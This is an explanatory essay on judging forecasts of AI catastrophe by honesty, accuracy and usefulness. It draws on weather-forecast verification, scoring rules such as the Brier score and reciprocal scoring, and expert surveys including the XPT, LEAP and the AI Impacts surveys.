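# Honesty, accuracy and usefulness in forecasts of AI risk

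## What are the three ways a forecast can be good?

Forecasts of AI risk are estimates of how likely artificial intelligence is to do serious harm by some date, from a costly accident to the extinction of humanity. Researchers collect them from AI scientists, economists, company leaders and people who have done well at forecasting other things. The same people often also forecast AI progress, such as the best model's score on a mathematics test by 2030. Progress forecasts tend to come due within a few years, when anyone can check them, but most forecasts of catastrophe take longer to come due.

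In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It asked participants how likely AI was to wipe out humanity or cut the population below 5,000 by 2100. The median superforecaster answered 0.38%, as Rose Hadshar reports in a post written with the institute. Superforecasters are generalists with an exceptional record on short-run questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. The median AI expert answered 3%, about eight times as much.

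Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this gap barely shrank over four months of discussion in which participants could earn money for good arguments. Both groups' forecasts ended roughly where they had started.

Nobody can wait until 2100 to find out which number is more accurate, and accuracy is only one of the three ways a forecast can be good. A forecast can also be honest, meaning that the forecaster published what she thought, and it can be useful to someone, which even a perfectly accurate number might not be.

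### Murphy's distinction

In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. *Consistency* is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster thinks. *Quality* is the match between forecasts and what happens. *Value* is the extra benefit, economic or other, that people get by using the forecast in their decisions.

Consistency is the only one of the three that is completely under the forecaster's control, as Brooks and Doswell (1996) point out in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, but it is hard for other people to verify. When they studied 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City, they could not assess consistency because they had no access to the forecasters' private judgments. They could not quantify value either, because they had not studied the people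 who used the forecasts. They focused almost entirely on quality because they could measure it. Research on AI forecasts also focuses mostly on quality, though it can't measure even that for the catastrophe questions.

Meteorologists call a lapse in consistency "hedging". *The impenetrable hedge* (Jolliffe, 2008) describes this usage, in which a forecaster hedges whenever their forecast differs from their judgement. The definition covers differences in either direction, although in everyday speech the word suggests caution. Someone who believes 20% and publishes 2% to avoid looking like a crank is hedging, and so is someone who believes 2% and publishes 20% to get attention.

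Quality has several aspects. Brooks and Doswell count ten in Murphy's essay, and a guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, lists nine. The main one is accuracy, or how close the forecasts come to the truth. Skill is accuracy compared with that of a simple method, such as assuming that tomorrow will be like today. Forecasts can do well on one aspect and badly on another. For example, someone who predicts the yearly average temperature every day will show no bias over the year but will still be wrong most days.

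### What consistency does not mean

Consistency in Murphy's sense can be confused with two other things. One is coherence, which means that a person's probabilities, taken together, obey the rules of probability. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and a 3% chance of one by 2100. Her forecasts are incoherent, since any catastrophe that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100. But if she believes both numbers, her forecasts are still consistent, because she has reported what she thinks. Forecasts can also be coherent without being consistent, as when a lobbyist publishes probabilities that obey the rules but that he doesn't believe.

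Consistency can also be confused with stability over time. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question it had first put to a panel of experts the previous summer, and published the result as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A panellist who changed her answer because she had changed her mind was consistent both times, while one who kept her old answer just to look steady was not.

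The term is even more confusing in finance, where "consistency" means steady errors. A CFA Institute (2013) digest of research on company-earnings forecasts defines it by how much an analyst's unexpected error varies. According to that research, sophisticated investors learn more from an analyst whose errors are predictable than from one who is more accurate but erratic, and analysts tend to bias their forecasts downward to make their errors predictable. Analysts who do this deliberately become more consistent in the financial sense by being inconsistent in Murphy's sense.

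### Scoring a probability

Most forecasts of AI risk are probability forecasts: the forecaster gives an event a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage, instead of a yes or no. Scoring has to wait for the question's *resolution*, the moment when it gets a known answer. (Meteorologists also use "resolution" for one of the aspects of quality, which is an unrelated sense.) The usual measure of accuracy is then the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over questions:

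$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given on question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For example, a forecaster gives 80% to a new AI model passing some test this year and 30% to a government blocking its release. If the model passes and no government blocks it, she scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ on the test and $(0.3-0)^2 = 0.09$ on the release, for an average of 0.065. Lower scores are better, zero is perfect, and answering 50% to everything gets 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and it also means that a forecaster gets her best expected score by publishing exactly what she believes.

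Under this measure, the superforecasters' headline figure of 0.38% in the XPT will score about 0.000014 if humanity is still around in 2100, and the experts' 3% will score 0.0009. Both scores look excellent, and the difference between them is tiny next to the errors people make on ordinary questions. If humanity is not around, both forecasts will score terribly, but no one will be left to calculate the scores.

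### How the three come apart

A made-up case shows that a forecast can be good in one way without being good in another. A health ministry worries that criminals will use AI to attack a hospital network in the coming year. An attack would cost 10 million. Protection costs 2 million and would prevent the whole loss, so on average it pays for itself if the chance of an attack is above 20%. The case has three versions, each with a different analyst advising the ministry, and the attack happens in all three.

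| Analyst | Believes | Publishes | Brier score | Effect on the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 10% | 0.81 | Buys nothing, loses 10 million |
| Ben | 10% | 70% | 0.09 | Buys protection, ends up 8 million better off |
| Clara | 90% | 90% | 0.01 | None: it had already bought protection |

Ana's forecast is honest but, on this occasion, very inaccurate. Ben privately agrees with her, but he raises his number because he is afraid of being blamed if he misses a disaster. By luck, his forecast looks accurate and saves the ministry a lot of money. Clara's forecast is honest and the most accurate, but it is useless to the ministry, which had already signed a contract it could not cancel.

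Ben's luck would not last over many forecasts. Suppose 10% was the right figure and there are a hundred such networks, ten of which suffer an attack. Ana's average Brier score is then 0.09 and Ben's is 0.45. Ministries that follow Ana buy no protection and lose 100 million in total, while those that follow Ben spend 200 million on protection. This agrees with Murphy's conclusion that when weather forecasters do not report their real judgment, the quality and value of their forecasts suffer too.

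There is a respectable argument for Ben's 70%, but an honest 10% is more useful because it lets the user decide for herself whether to act on a low probability. The CAWCR guide allows that deliberately over-forecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, may be justified when a miss would do great harm. People who worry about AI may find this reasoning attractive, since a missed catastrophe is about as harmful as a miss can be. But a user who is given 70% cannot tell how much of it is evidence and how much is Ben's idea of what she ought to do. If the consequences for her differ from the ones he had in mind, she may make the wrong decision.

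Murphy also pointed out that better quality doesn't always bring more value. Suppose a fourth analyst can tell which half of the hundred networks face a 5% risk and which half face 15%. She knows more than Ana, and her average Brier score is slightly better, at 0.0875. But both of her figures are under 20%, so the ministries still buy nothing and lose 100 million.

Real weather forecasts show the same thing. In Oklahoma City, human forecasters missed the day's high by 2.80°F on average, against 3.04°F for a simple average of two computer-based forecasts. Brooks and Doswell left open whether that quarter of a degree was useful. They thought it would not be for many users, though a power company planning its load can save tens of thousands of dollars from small improvements. The CAWCR guide gives a clearer example. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always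 right, but nobody learns anything from it. The guide also describes the reverse case, in which a computer model predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. That forecast scores poorly by most standard measures but can still be very useful to the person writing the public forecast.

The XPT contains a case similar to Clara's. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid various existential risks, and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share on both questions. So the eightfold disagreement over extinction made no difference to which risk they put first for a little extra money or talent. The disagreement may matter more for larger sums. When asked after the tournament how they would divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on such risks,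 the superforecasters put nuclear war ahead of AI.

### The two main studies

Much of the evidence on what experts and superforecasters think about AI comes from two projects of the Forecasting Research Institute. One of them, the XPT, ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Published accounts differ on how many were in each group. Hadshar's post lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while a companion post by Bridget Williams lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's table shows 88 superforecasters answering the question about AI and extinction. The experts' 3% estimate comes from only 29 AI specialists.

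*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), written a few months before the XPT, argued that forecasting tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk, where the stakes are extreme and feedback on accuracy comes slowly. The XPT's designers therefore gave it four stages, built around argument as much as prediction. Participants began by forecasting alone and writing down their reasons. Later the organisers put them into teams, and each team wrote up the strongest case for its median forecast, the plausible cases for going higher or lower, and the main points of dispute.

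The organisers paid for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. They could not sensibly base payments on outcomes for dates after 2030, so they used what they called reciprocal scoring, which rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say. That choice affects all three kinds of goodness. A person can earn a high reciprocal score by knowing her colleagues well, even if she knows nothing about the year 2100.

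The tournament had 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 that had resolved by mid-2025, on topics such as AI benchmarks, nuclear weapons and the price of hydrogen. The next batch is due to resolve in 2030.

About 42% of the experts said they had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%. Readers quoted these figures from the full paper in the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The experts could still be right, but their 3% median describes the specialists who signed up and stayed, and they may well be more worried than AI specialists in general.

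The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the institute's attempt at a running record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design (this is Connacher Murphy, not the meteorologist). The panel began monthly surveys in June 2025, and at launch it had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The organisers sought experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult: much-cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and influential policy specialists. They made that choice with value in mind, and it isn't evidence that these people forecast well. The superforecasters qualified on their records, most of them by finishing a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community.

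Most LEAP questions concern AI progress and adoption, and many require a numerical estimate, so panellists give a range as well as a best guess. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, and saw a three-in-four chance that the figure would be at least 9%. Other questions are vaguer, such as whether AI progress will be "slow", "moderate" or "rapid". For that question, the organisers wrote out the three scenarios and had panellists predict which one the average panel member will choose in 2030. On average, the experts gave "rapid" 23%. Polling the panel is not an ideal way to resolve the question, but it ensures that there will be an answer.

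LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked for conditional forecasts of catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and at 10% if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Neither figure is an update of the 3% from 2022, which was about extinction. The nearest match in the XPT is its question about catastrophe, which used the same 10% threshold but set no condition on the pace of progress. The AI experts' median on that question was 12%, and the superforecasters' was 2.13%.

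## Do forecasters have reason to say what they believe?

Outsiders can't directly check whether the experts and superforecasters in the XPT believed the percentages they gave, but they can look at the forecasters' incentives. Scoring rules can give a forecaster a reason to be honest, at least on questions that resolve in time for the forecaster to be paid.

### How the Brier score pays for honesty

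Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ and reports $q$. If the event happens, her Brier score is $(1-q)^2$, and if it doesn't, her score is $q^2$. Before she knows the outcome, her expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

Her report does not affect the last term, $p(1-p)$. The term $(q-p)^2$ is zero when she reports what she believes and positive otherwise, so her expected score is lowest at $q=p$. A scoring rule is *proper* if no report beats the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. Wilson's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* describes strictly proper scores as the ones that encourage consistency in Murphy's sense.

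Some sensible-looking scores give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. If the score were the plain distance between the report and the outcome, without squaring it, a forecaster who believed the probability was $p$ and reported $q$ would expect a score of $p + q(1-2p)$. Lower scores are better, and for every belief below 50% this one is lowest at $q=0$. Forecasters who think a catastrophe is 3% likely and those who think it is 40% likely should therefore both report zero. *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) finds the same fault in a related rule for quantities such as temperature, which rewards forecasters for putting too much probability on the most likely values.

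Prizes can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs even under a proper score. The proof applies to a forecaster who wants a low score on average, but some forecasters want to win. If ten people all believe an event has a 3% chance of happening and only the best score earns a prize, one who reports 0% while the others report 3% will win 97% of the time.

### Why the incentive fails for extinction

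The Brier score gives forecasters only a weak reason to be honest about probabilities near zero. Someone who believes 3%, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100, but reports the superforecasters' 0.38% adds $(0.0038-0.03)^2$, or about 0.0007, to her expected score. If the organisers pay $1,000 minus $1,000 times the Brier score, her false report costs her 69 cents on average, which a little embarrassment about reporting 3% could easily outweigh. By comparison, someone who believes 50% and reports 20% loses $90 on average.

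The Ignorance score, which Bröcker and Smith also discuss, would give forecasters somewhat more reason to report what they believe. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper, but it penalizes errors near zero much more. If a forecaster believes the probability is 3% but reports 0.38%, their expected Ignorance score rises by about 27%, compared with about 2% for the Brier score. Anyone who reports exactly zero for an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad Ignorance score.

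No rule of this kind works for extinction, because nobody will be around to collect or pay if it happens. A forecaster's score therefore only matters to her if humanity survives. In that case, if she reported a probability $q$ of extinction, her Brier score is $q^2$, which is best when she reports zero, whatever she believes. Distant dates also weaken the incentive, since at 5% interest a dollar due in 2100 was worth about two cents when the XPT took place.

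Good outcomes can distort the incentive too. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, gives the example of asking whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. Prize money would be worth little if it did, so forecasters have a reason to say no.

### Paying people to predict each other

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its long-run questions, lets organisers pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021, *Reciprocal Scoring*). Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records, divide them into independent groups, and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to another group's median. If she expects that group to look hard for the truth, she should predict its median by giving her own best estimate of the truth.

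The weakness of rewarding forecasters for agreeing is that they can agree on a bad answer. In the paper's example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three have settled on one of these answers, none of them gains by changing hers alone.

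The argument that rules out lazy answers assumes that at least one forecaster always does the work and that the others know this. It also assumes that the prize is large enough to pay for the effort, and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. The last assumption is hard to accept for AI extinction, since the estimates of the XPT's two groups still differed by a factor of about eight after four months of argument.

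The authors' own model shows what happens when it fails. A forecaster cares about being close to the truth, with weight $\alpha$, and about being close to the others' average, with weight $\pi$, which the organisers set through the size of the prize. Her best report is then a weighted average:

$$q = \frac{\alpha \times \text{her belief} + \pi \times \text{what she expects others to say}}{\alpha + \pi}$$

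In the model, a forecaster has no reason to think the others are biased, so she expects their forecasts to match her belief, and she reports it. But suppose she believes the probability is 3% and expects the others to say 0.38%. She does best to report 1.69% if the prize and the truth have equal weight, and 0.64% if the prize has nine times the weight of the truth. A larger prize, which is meant to encourage effort, therefore moves her report closer to what she expects the others to say.

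Karger and colleagues recognise the danger, and their remedy is to recruit forecasters with such good track records that nobody expects them to be biased. This works for questions similar to those the forecasters have already been tested on. But nobody has a track record on human extinction, and a specialist may reasonably think that generalists are wrong about her subject.

Private information creates a similar problem. A forecaster who has read a revealing article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other group won't have seen it. The paper suggests using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. The chance is higher if they read the same blogs and attend the same conferences, because they then tend to miss the same things.

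Forecasters could also cheat by agreeing on their answers with a friend in the other group. To prevent this, the paper recommends keeping team membership anonymous and comparing each forecast with those of several teams.

Karger and colleagues also tested the method in an experiment with 1,284 people recruited online. In early June 2021, the participants made predictions about Covid cases, the weather, oil prices and other matters for the end of that month. One group could win $100 prizes for the five best Brier scores. A second group could win the same prizes for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win $100 only by lottery.

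The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring.

This is good evidence that the method can produce accurate forecasts, but much weaker evidence about honesty. The participants were guessing what superforecasters would say about ordinary questions due in under a month, and few would have had strong reasons to think the superforecasters wrong. Someone who thinks the reference group is badly mistaken about AI has a reason to give the answer they expect from the group instead of their own. In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how various policies would affect Covid deaths. Their answers converged, but the method rewards people for converging, so their agreement is poor evidence that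 they were right.

### Other ways to score without an outcome

Reciprocal scoring is a form of peer prediction, which scores people's answers against one another. The simplest version pays two people for giving similar answers. Karger and colleagues cite a theoretical result that this brings out what both people know and know that the other knows. It misses anything that only one of them knows, which is a serious loss if a few specialists understand a risk that others don't.

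The *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, does more to protect minority views. It asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer, and gives a bonus to answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% of researchers say that an AI catastrophe is more likely than not, but the group predicted that only 20% would, that answer earns a bonus even though most of the researchers rejected it.

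The method assumes that people start from the same general picture and treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone with an unusual view should then expect it to be more common than other people do. This assumption is doubtful for AI risk, because researchers have argued about it in public for years and many know roughly how opinion divides. Someone who knows the split learns nothing about it from her own opinion, and she can score higher by naming whichever answer she expects to be surprisingly popular.

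Self-resolving markets apply a similar idea to trading. Forecasters revise a public probability one after another until the market closes at a random moment. The organisers then score the earlier forecasts against one of the last forecasts, as if it were the outcome. This assumes that late forecasters are honest and that they know more than early ones because they have seen all the earlier forecasts. But if everyone expects later forecasters to stick with a fashionable number, nobody profits by moving away from it.

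Organisers can avoid some of this pressure by asking separately for a person's own belief and her prediction of other people's answers, and paying only for the prediction. She then has no reason to shift her own answer towards the group's, though she isn't paid to state it honestly either. The Forecasting Research Institute described the XPT's bonuses as a test of whether persuasiveness and skill at predicting others are early signs of long-run reliability. The lasting gap between experts and superforecasters suggests that the bonuses did not lead everyone to the same number, though they could still have encouraged agreement within each group.

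### Reasons to shade a forecast

Payments from organisers usually matter less to a forecaster than other incentives, most obviously reputation. A forecaster who is wrong along with everyone else is rarely blamed, while one who is wrong alone may look foolish, so it is safer to stay near the crowd. This is one cause of herding, though moving towards the crowd can also be honest if the forecaster treats other people's views as evidence and changes her mind. The crowd's effect depends on who is in it. Forecasters in a sceptical university department may lower their estimates for fear of seeming alarmist, while those at an organisation devoted to preventing AI catastrophe may raise theirs for fear of seeming complacent.

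Money and politics also give forecasters reasons to misstate their beliefs. A charity that works on AI risk can raise funds more easily if the risk looks large, and an advocate may publish whatever number she thinks will lead to the right law. Others adjust their forecasts out of kindness, giving a lower figure to a frightened audience or a higher one to a careless audience.

In at least one documented case, weather forecasters withheld their uncertainty to protect their credibility. Curry (2012), in *The weatherman is not a moron*, quotes the statistician Nate Silver's account. In April 1997 the US National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet in Grand Forks, North Dakota, where the levees could handle 52 feet. The service's past errors implied about a 35% chance that the river would overtop them, but it published only the 49-foot figure. The river reached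 54 feet, and the flood damaged or destroyed more than three quarters of the city's homes. The forecasters later told researchers they had feared that the public would lose confidence in the forecast if they admitted any uncertainty.

### The wet bias

Television rain forecasts are the best-measured example of a bias that may come from trying to please an audience. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared about 169,000 forecasts from the American broadcaster's website with the weather at 42 places between 2004 and 2006. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. This tendency to overstate the chance of rain is called the "wet bias". Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were fairly well calibrated.

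Weather forecasters may overstate the chance of rain to avoid angering viewers. In the article that Curry quotes, Silver wrote that people don't complain when they expect rain and get sunshine, but they curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president at The Weather Channel, told Silver that if its forecasts had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble."

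The bias could also have been an accident, according to an explanation Bickel and Kim worked out with help from Rose, who was then designing the channel's software. The channel's forecasters set the chance of rain indirectly. They changed a description, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program adjusted the numbers to fit. The program seemed to treat all chances below 30% as nearly the same.

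Later data make the simple explanation less convincing. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) studied almost 13 million forecasts, including some from the National Weather Service. The table shows how many percentage points the average next-day forecast probability of rain was above or below the actual frequency.

| Next-day forecasts | October–March | April–September |
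|---|---|---|
| The Weather Channel, 2004–2006 | +1.4 | +6.4 |
| The Weather Channel, 2008–2010 | +3.2 | +0.6 |
| National Weather Service, 2008–2010 | −1.7 | −3.0 |

The Weather Channel's bias was larger in the warm months in the first study and in the cold months in the second. A steady wish to please viewers would not obviously explain this difference, although the two studies covered different places. The public agency's figures were too low, partly because it generally did not display chances of 10% or less and the analysis counted missing figures as zero.

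The wet bias shows how hard it is to prove that forecasters are not reporting what they believe. Even millions of forecasts can show only that the published numbers were too high. Showing that the forecasters believed lower numbers requires evidence of what they thought, such as Rose's remark. For AI catastrophe there is not even a record of outcomes, so researchers cannot measure any bias in the forecasts or trace it to a motive.

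### Who has a stake in AI forecasts?

The leaders of AI companies have commercial reasons both to overstate and to understate their forecasts. Predicting very powerful AI within a few years can attract investors, customers and staff. A high estimate of the danger can make a company's products seem powerful and its leaders responsible. But it can also frighten customers and invite strict regulation, which gives leaders a reason to publish a low estimate.

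None of this shows that any particular leader is dishonest. Leaders may have a stake in AI because of what they believe, since someone who expects AI to transform the world soon is more likely than a sceptic to start an AI company. Dismissing a forecast because of a suspected motive is also risky. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that many people accused him of believing company leaders' hype when he published an essay in March 2025. He now thinks he underestimated the pace of progress in that essay.

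Other forecasters have interests too. Safety researchers may depend on donors who worry about AI, and academics have earlier public positions to defend. *The extinction tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, raises the possibility that superforecasters have picked up a downward bias from tournaments and prediction markets, where nobody can profit by forecasting extinction correctly. It also raises the possibility that experts might be unconsciously seeking prestige.

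People who study forecasts also have funders. Open Philanthropy, which makes grants for AI safety, helped pay for the research on reciprocal scoring. Karger and colleagues registered the design and analysis of their first experiment in advance, which limited how much anyone's hopes could influence the result.

Anonymous surveys deal with some of these problems. A researcher can give a high estimate without upsetting her employer, or a low one without upsetting her friends. But she can still exaggerate to influence the published result. Reporting a median instead of an average limits the effect of exaggeration. The XPT's 3% estimate came from 29 experts. In a group that size, one person who raises her answer from 3% to 50% adds 1.6 percentage points to the average but moves the median, at most, to the next answer up.

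Anonymity also doesn't make people think carefully. In the reciprocal-scoring experiment, the control group had no reason to be accurate, spent less time on the survey and made larger errors. Todd, a LEAP panellist, calls his own forecasts there "rushed". A rushed answer may be sincere, but the forecaster may not have much of a belief to report.

### The most likely date and the middle date

Even when forecasters say what they believe, a forecast can mislead readers who mistake one kind of estimate for another. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes a very rapid advance to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people. As Todd points out, the scenario followed the course its authors thought most likely (the mode). Their median estimate for when such AI would arrive was later.

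The mode and the median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives the arrival of such a system a 20% chance in 2027, 15% in 2028, and 10% in each of the next two years, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027, although she thinks there is an 80% chance that this year is wrong. Her median is 2030, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape, because an invention can arrive only a little earlier than expected but may arrive decades later.

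A forecast that tells the most likely story is consistent in Murphy's sense if its authors believe that story is the most likely and present it that way. The early date in the title of *AI 2027* is not evidence that its authors privately expected something else. But a reader who takes 2027 for their median will think they expected AGI sooner than they did. Planners need the whole range of dates, since a government that prepares only for the most likely one may be too early or too late.

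### Can actions reveal what people believe?

Bets seem like a good test of whether forecasters believe what they say, because lying can lose them money. In late 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of AI catastrophe, took part in a series of debates. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* expresses disappointment that the debates did not lead to a string of $100,000 bets. It takes this to mean that some people who expect disaster lack strong enough views about the near future to bet on them. But people also avoid large bets because they dislike risk, can't spare the money or don't trust the other side to pay.

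A bet on extinction itself is possible if the sceptic pays first. Suppose he gives a worried forecaster $1,000 now, and she repays him on an agreed date if humanity still exists. Leaving interest aside, she breaks even by promising $1,031 if she thinks the chance of extinction by then is 3%, and $1,004 if she thinks it is 0.38%. Over several years, ordinary interest would be much larger than the difference between those repayments. Such bets can expose someone who insincerely claims that extinction is nearly certain, but they can't distinguish a forecaster who believes 3% from one who believes 0.38%, the two XPT medians.

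Investments are even harder to interpret. Someone who buys shares in an AI company probably expects it to make money. She may also think there is a 10% chance that AI will kill her and still buy the shares, because they can be a good investment in the other 90% of cases. Founders and employees often hold shares because their companies pay them in shares.

Comparing forecasters' private and public statements comes closer to testing directly whether they say what they believe. The Grand Forks forecasters' admission is strong evidence because it explains why they left something out and reflected badly on them. Private remarks by people in AI deserve more caution if they were made to a donor, an investor or a possible recruit, since the speaker also has a reason to adjust what they say to those listeners. The dates of the statements matter too, since people change their minds.

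Experiments on groups could reveal more than trying to work out whether individual forecasters are being honest. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of a panel that their forecasts will be published under their names, and promise the other half anonymity. A clear difference between the two halves' answers would show that publicity changes what people report, without anyone having to guess who was being dishonest.

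## Do the published numbers capture a belief at all?

A forecaster with no reason to mislead anyone may have no probability in mind until somebody asks her for one. If she makes one up on the spot, it may depend on details of the question that have nothing to do with AI. Her forecast may not reflect any real judgment, even though she isn't hedging by hiding a different number.

### Percentages and odds

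The XPT's organisers found an extreme example when they surveyed college graduates about the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Some respondents answered in percentages. Others saw example odds for rare events and answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were almost a million times lower. A millionfold drop would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. By comparison, the XPT's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight.

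Someone with a settled belief of 5% could just as easily write it as 1 in 20, so most of the graduates probably had something vaguer in mind. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT report, one reader suggested that some people just want to say that AI extinction is possible but extremely unlikely, and do so with wildly different numbers in the two formats. People mostly see odds used for long shots such as winning the lottery, and percentages used for things like elections, where the chances usually lie between 5% and 95%. To this reader, 0.1% felt like a low estimate and 1 in 1,000 felt like a high one, although they are equal.

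An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected, because most of the experts had already formed views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader agreed but pointed out that a much smaller effect could still matter. If switching to odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four, the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 263,000 and the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 333,000. The experts would then be slightly less worried than the superforecasters.

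Neither side had data on experts or superforecasters. The employee's argument is plausible, especially for specialists who had been quoting a probability of doom for years. Few people changed their minds during the XPT, but this is weak evidence that their numbers reflected beliefs, because someone who picks a number influenced by the percentage format may then defend it for four months. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. That could reflect a general view of how fragile civilisation is, or just a habit of choosing larger numbers.

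The survey changed both the format and the examples, so it is also unclear which made the difference. Another commenter proposed separating the two by showing one group percentages for very rare events, such as a random newborn becoming US president, and another group odds for common ones, such as a die landing on five. If the examples matter more, the group answering in percentages should now give the lower estimates.

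The institute's employee said that forecasters' handling of low probabilities was "very little studied" and that a project on it was under way. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a response to the institute's plans, recommends trying comparative judgments and suggests giving less weight to forecasters who handle small probabilities badly. A comparison could show that a forecaster doesn't believe the number she gave. Someone who has written "1 in 20 million" might hesitate when asked if she thinks extinction from AI is less likely than a particular American baby growing up to be president.

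### Every task, but not every job

AI researchers know far more about AI than the average college graduate, but their answers can depend on the question too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey of 2,778 researchers, run by the research project AI Impacts in autumn 2023. Some estimated when unaided machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

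An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. The chance of full automation by a given date should therefore be at least as high as the chance of machines beating people at every task by then. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) sets out the raw answers, in which researchers gave full automation the lower chance. The table shows the median answers of researchers who estimated the chance of each milestone within a set number of years.

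| Time from the survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Anyone who gave both 30% and 2% for the next 20 years would be incoherent. No researcher seems to have done so, because AI Impacts asked the two questions of different groups, one of 1,714 people and one of 774. But it assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have held much the same beliefs. If every researcher's beliefs were coherent and both questions measured them accurately, the median for occupations would be at least as high as the median for tasks.

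Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they list some possibilities. Only the researchers forecasting tasks were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the others may have allowed for a war or some other disaster. This can't explain much of the gap on its own. A researcher who held both median views for the next 20 years would have to put the chance of such a disruption at 93% or more, since a 7% chance of no disruption, multiplied by 30%, already gives about 2%.

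The occupation questions may also have made people think about hard cases. Before forecasting full automation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Some may have been thinking of physical work, or of when employers would replace people, though the survey told them to consider only what would be feasible. The physical-work explanation doesn't fit well with the jobs they named, since the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77.

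Whatever its cause, the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations was more than 60 years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, as *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* points out. In the 2016 survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes, the median researcher thought it would take 100 years for full automation of labour to become 50% likely. From 2022 to 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier, but they were still almost 70 years apart.

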